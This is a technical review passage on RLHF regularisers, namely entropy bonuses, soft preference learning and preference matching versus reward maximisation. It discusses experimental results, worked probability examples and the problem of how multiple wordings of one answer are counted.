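If an entropy bonus at full weight produces nonsense, a developer might try a smaller one. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether entropy could replace the KL penalty in online training. They had good reason to expect that it might, because applying DPO's derivation to reward plus entropy gives a loss with no reference model, and adding length normalisation and a margin turns that loss into SimPO, which works well offline.

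They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where ordinary RLHF works well, every model trained with the entropy bonus overoptimised, whatever the bonus's weight. At $10^{-7}$, the smallest model trained stably and beat its fine-tuned starting point, but it did about as well without the bonus. The largest model behaved similarly. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised even at $5\times10^{-8}$, and none of its runs beat the starting point.

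Entropy tended to rise in the runs that failed and fall in the stable ones. Çağatan and Akgün attribute this to the regularisers. The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference, which pulls it back. The entropy bonus rewards a response more the less probable it is, so it does nothing to stop the policy drifting towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly.

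They checked this explanation by reversing the sign of the bonus, so that training penalised entropy. This prevented overoptimisation in the smallest model at $10^{-6}$, but no weight they tried gave the 2.8-billion-parameter model a stable improvement. Limiting the size of each update more strictly didn't help that model either. There is therefore fairly good evidence that entropy is an unreliable safeguard, but weaker evidence that it causes the failures. Each setting had only one training run, so the odd result that the middle-sized model was the worst could be partly due to chance.

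These experiments don't test preference matching itself, because Çağatan and Akgün divided the entropy bonus by length to stop the model from increasing the bonus with longer summaries. For a 50-token summary, a coefficient of 1 therefore gives a weight of only 0.02 on the entropy of the whole response. Among summaries of that length, the optimal policy would raise the human odds to the 50th power, which makes it close to the single-answer policy. Together with the OPT result, this indicates that entropy alone favours nonsense at full weight, and at a much lower weight neither matches preferences nor keeps the policy near normal text.

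It is less clear why SimPO avoids these failures offline. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed dataset and the margin partly substitute for a reference model. During DPO training of the smallest model, the reference's log-odds between preferred and rejected responses stayed within a narrow range, much like a fixed margin.

They also had trouble reproducing other results. They left Anthropic's dialogues out of the study because DPO didn't beat the fine-tuned model on them and its results varied greatly between runs. This is another reason to be cautious about Hu and colleagues' comparison of EXPO with DPO on those dialogues. Çağatan and Akgün also couldn't reproduce the benefits of χ² regularisation, the idea behind χPO.

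### Separating entropy from the reference

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, keep both entropy and the reference but give them separate weights. RLHF's KL penalty is the sum of two parts, an entropy bonus and a *cross-entropy* penalty on responses that the reference finds improbable, and β multiplies both. Their method, soft preference learning (SPL), maximises

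$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]+\alpha\,H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy. (This α is unrelated to PRO's.) When α=β, the method is ordinary RLHF. In general, the optimal log-odds are

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

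There is also a DPO-style loss with the same optimum, which needs no reward model:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\Big).$$

Slocum and colleagues single out α=1 as the setting for proportional representation. Strictly, it matches preferences only if the reference is even or β is zero. The formula implies that another choice, which they don't discuss, does better. If α=1+β, the optimum averages the reference's log-odds and people's, as in the version of EXPO that Hu and colleagues set aside. The objective is then reward plus entropy, with a weight of 1, minus the usual KL penalty with a weight of β. In the A/B example, the probability of A becomes:

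| Setting | Matched reference | Even reference |
|---|---|---|
| α=0.1, β=0.1 (ordinary RLHF or DPO) | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| α=0.2, β=0.1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| α=1, β=0.1 | 0.821 | 0.8 |
| α=1.1, β=0.1 | 0.8 | 0.779 |
| α=2, β=1 | 0.8 | 0.667 |

With α=1+β, the policy stays at 0.8 for every β if the reference is matched. If the reference is even, the policy moves from 0.5 towards 0.8 as β falls from infinity to zero. This rule passes both of Hu and colleagues' tests, and so does the DPO-style loss when preferences are known. That loss expresses the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does, so doing this doesn't by itself make a loss fail the tests. Theorem 3.1 doesn't apply to the DPO-style loss because the policy and the reference have different weights, so the loss isn't a function of their ratio. With one label per pair, however, the loss has no finite optimum.

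Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B models at β=0.1 and varied α from 0.1 to 1.1, so the last setting happens to satisfy this rule. On Anthropic's dialogues, they compared SPL with raising the sampling temperature, the standard way to make a trained model's output more varied, which flattens the probability distribution over next tokens. They plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality, and SPL offered the better trade-off in all nine combinations. It also beat more elaborate sampling methods in six of them.

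Quality nevertheless fell as α grew, and the best results came from values of α between β and 1. The formula suggests one reason. At α=1.1 and β=0.1, the optimum takes the 11th root of the reference's odds. If the reference makes one response a billion times less probable than another, the root shrinks that penalty to a factor of only about 6.6. Slocum and colleagues report that SPL never produced mostly nonsense, perhaps because training stopped well short of that optimum.

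### For and against matching

Whether preference matching is worth doing depends on the target. Slocum and colleagues argue for it using a question about the best way to reduce income inequality. In an imagined survey, 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If these shares are the preference-matching probabilities and the reference policy gives each answer equal probability, the optimal RLHF policy at β=0.1 puts 99.996% of its probability on the minimum wage. If many people consult such a model, the most common opinion could look like the only one.

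They extend the argument to wording and methods. They say that when people barely care which of two synonyms a model uses, the optimal RLHF policy picks one nearly all the time. This overstates the effect at common settings. If the reference policy uses both words equally often and people prefer one 51% of the time, the optimal policy uses the preferred word 60% of the time at β=0.1, though 98% at β=0.01.

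Their experiments suggest that more variety helps on hard problems. On the hardest of 200 school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, SPL solved 10% more than DPO, and it needed 84 attempts to equal DPO's result. DPO did better on easy and medium problems. SPL also made the models' confidence on multiple-choice questions more accurate without reducing the number of correct answers. But these results support less concentration, not matching. SPL did well in the mathematics test with α only 1.2 times β, and at that setting its exact optimum in the A/B example is still almost always A.

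The best-known objection to preference matching is Rafailov and colleagues' example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Xiao and colleagues largely accept this and want matching only on prompts whose answers depend on opinion or taste. But their regulariser treats every prompt alike, so a developer would first have to separate those prompts from the rest.

The misconception is also a weak argument for the single-answer policy, because maximising helps only when most evaluators are right. Suppose evaluators choose whichever response agrees with their own belief. If 45% hold the misconception, matching repeats it 45% of the time and maximising never does. If 55% hold it, matching repeats it 55% of the time and maximising always does. Better evidence about which response is true, from experts or from checking the facts, is what is needed here, and it would improve the results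 under both targets.

Noise in the labels is a stronger objection. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in Anthropic's dialogues, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. If everybody prefers A but one label in five is a mistake, the data show an 80% preference for A, and a policy that matches them gives the worse answer a fifth of the time. DPO's tendency to exaggerate the majority would then be useful, because it works like a majority vote. The labels alone don't show whether a 20% minority holds a different view or made a mistake.

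Matching is also an odd way to represent minority opinions, because someone who asks the question about inequality once gets one of the four opinions at random, with a one-in-ten chance of hearing only the case for lower taxes. A response that sets out all four would inform that person better. Most people might also prefer it to any single opinion, in which case the single-answer policy could give it every time. Matching makes more sense for stories, names or attempts at a proof, where the aim is variety across many responses.

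### Counting wordings

Matching has a further problem that would remain even with perfect data. Suppose there are two equally good wordings of A, and people prefer each of them to B at 4 to 1. The preference-matching probabilities are in the ratio 4 to 4 to 1, so each wording gets 4/9 and B gets 1/9. The model now gives A's meaning 89% of the time instead of 80%, although nobody's opinion has changed. With ten wordings of A, the figure is 98%. If instead B has ten wordings and A has one, A's share falls to 29%, and the minority's answer dominates. (Economists know this as the red bus/blue bus problem: under the same model of choice, painting half the buses a different colour makes more people take the bus.)

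The large amount of meaningless text is the same problem on a larger scale, because preference matching gives weight to every distinct string. EXPO has the same target, so its policy also depends on the number of wordings when λ is small.

Ordinary RLHF largely avoids the problem because the reference divides its probability among the wordings. If the reference assigns 0.25 to each wording of A and 0.5 to B, the optimum at β=1 gives A's meaning a total of 0.8, the same as with one wording. The single-answer policy also avoids the problem, since it picks one wording of A and never gives B.

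A developer could instead try to match the shares of meanings, giving A's meaning 0.8 in total and dividing that between its wordings in proportion to their probabilities under the reference model. This would require a way to decide when two responses mean the same thing. It would also depart from the definition of matching that Hu and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues use, because each wording of A would have a probability of 0.4, only twice B's 0.2, although people prefer each wording to B at 4 to 1.
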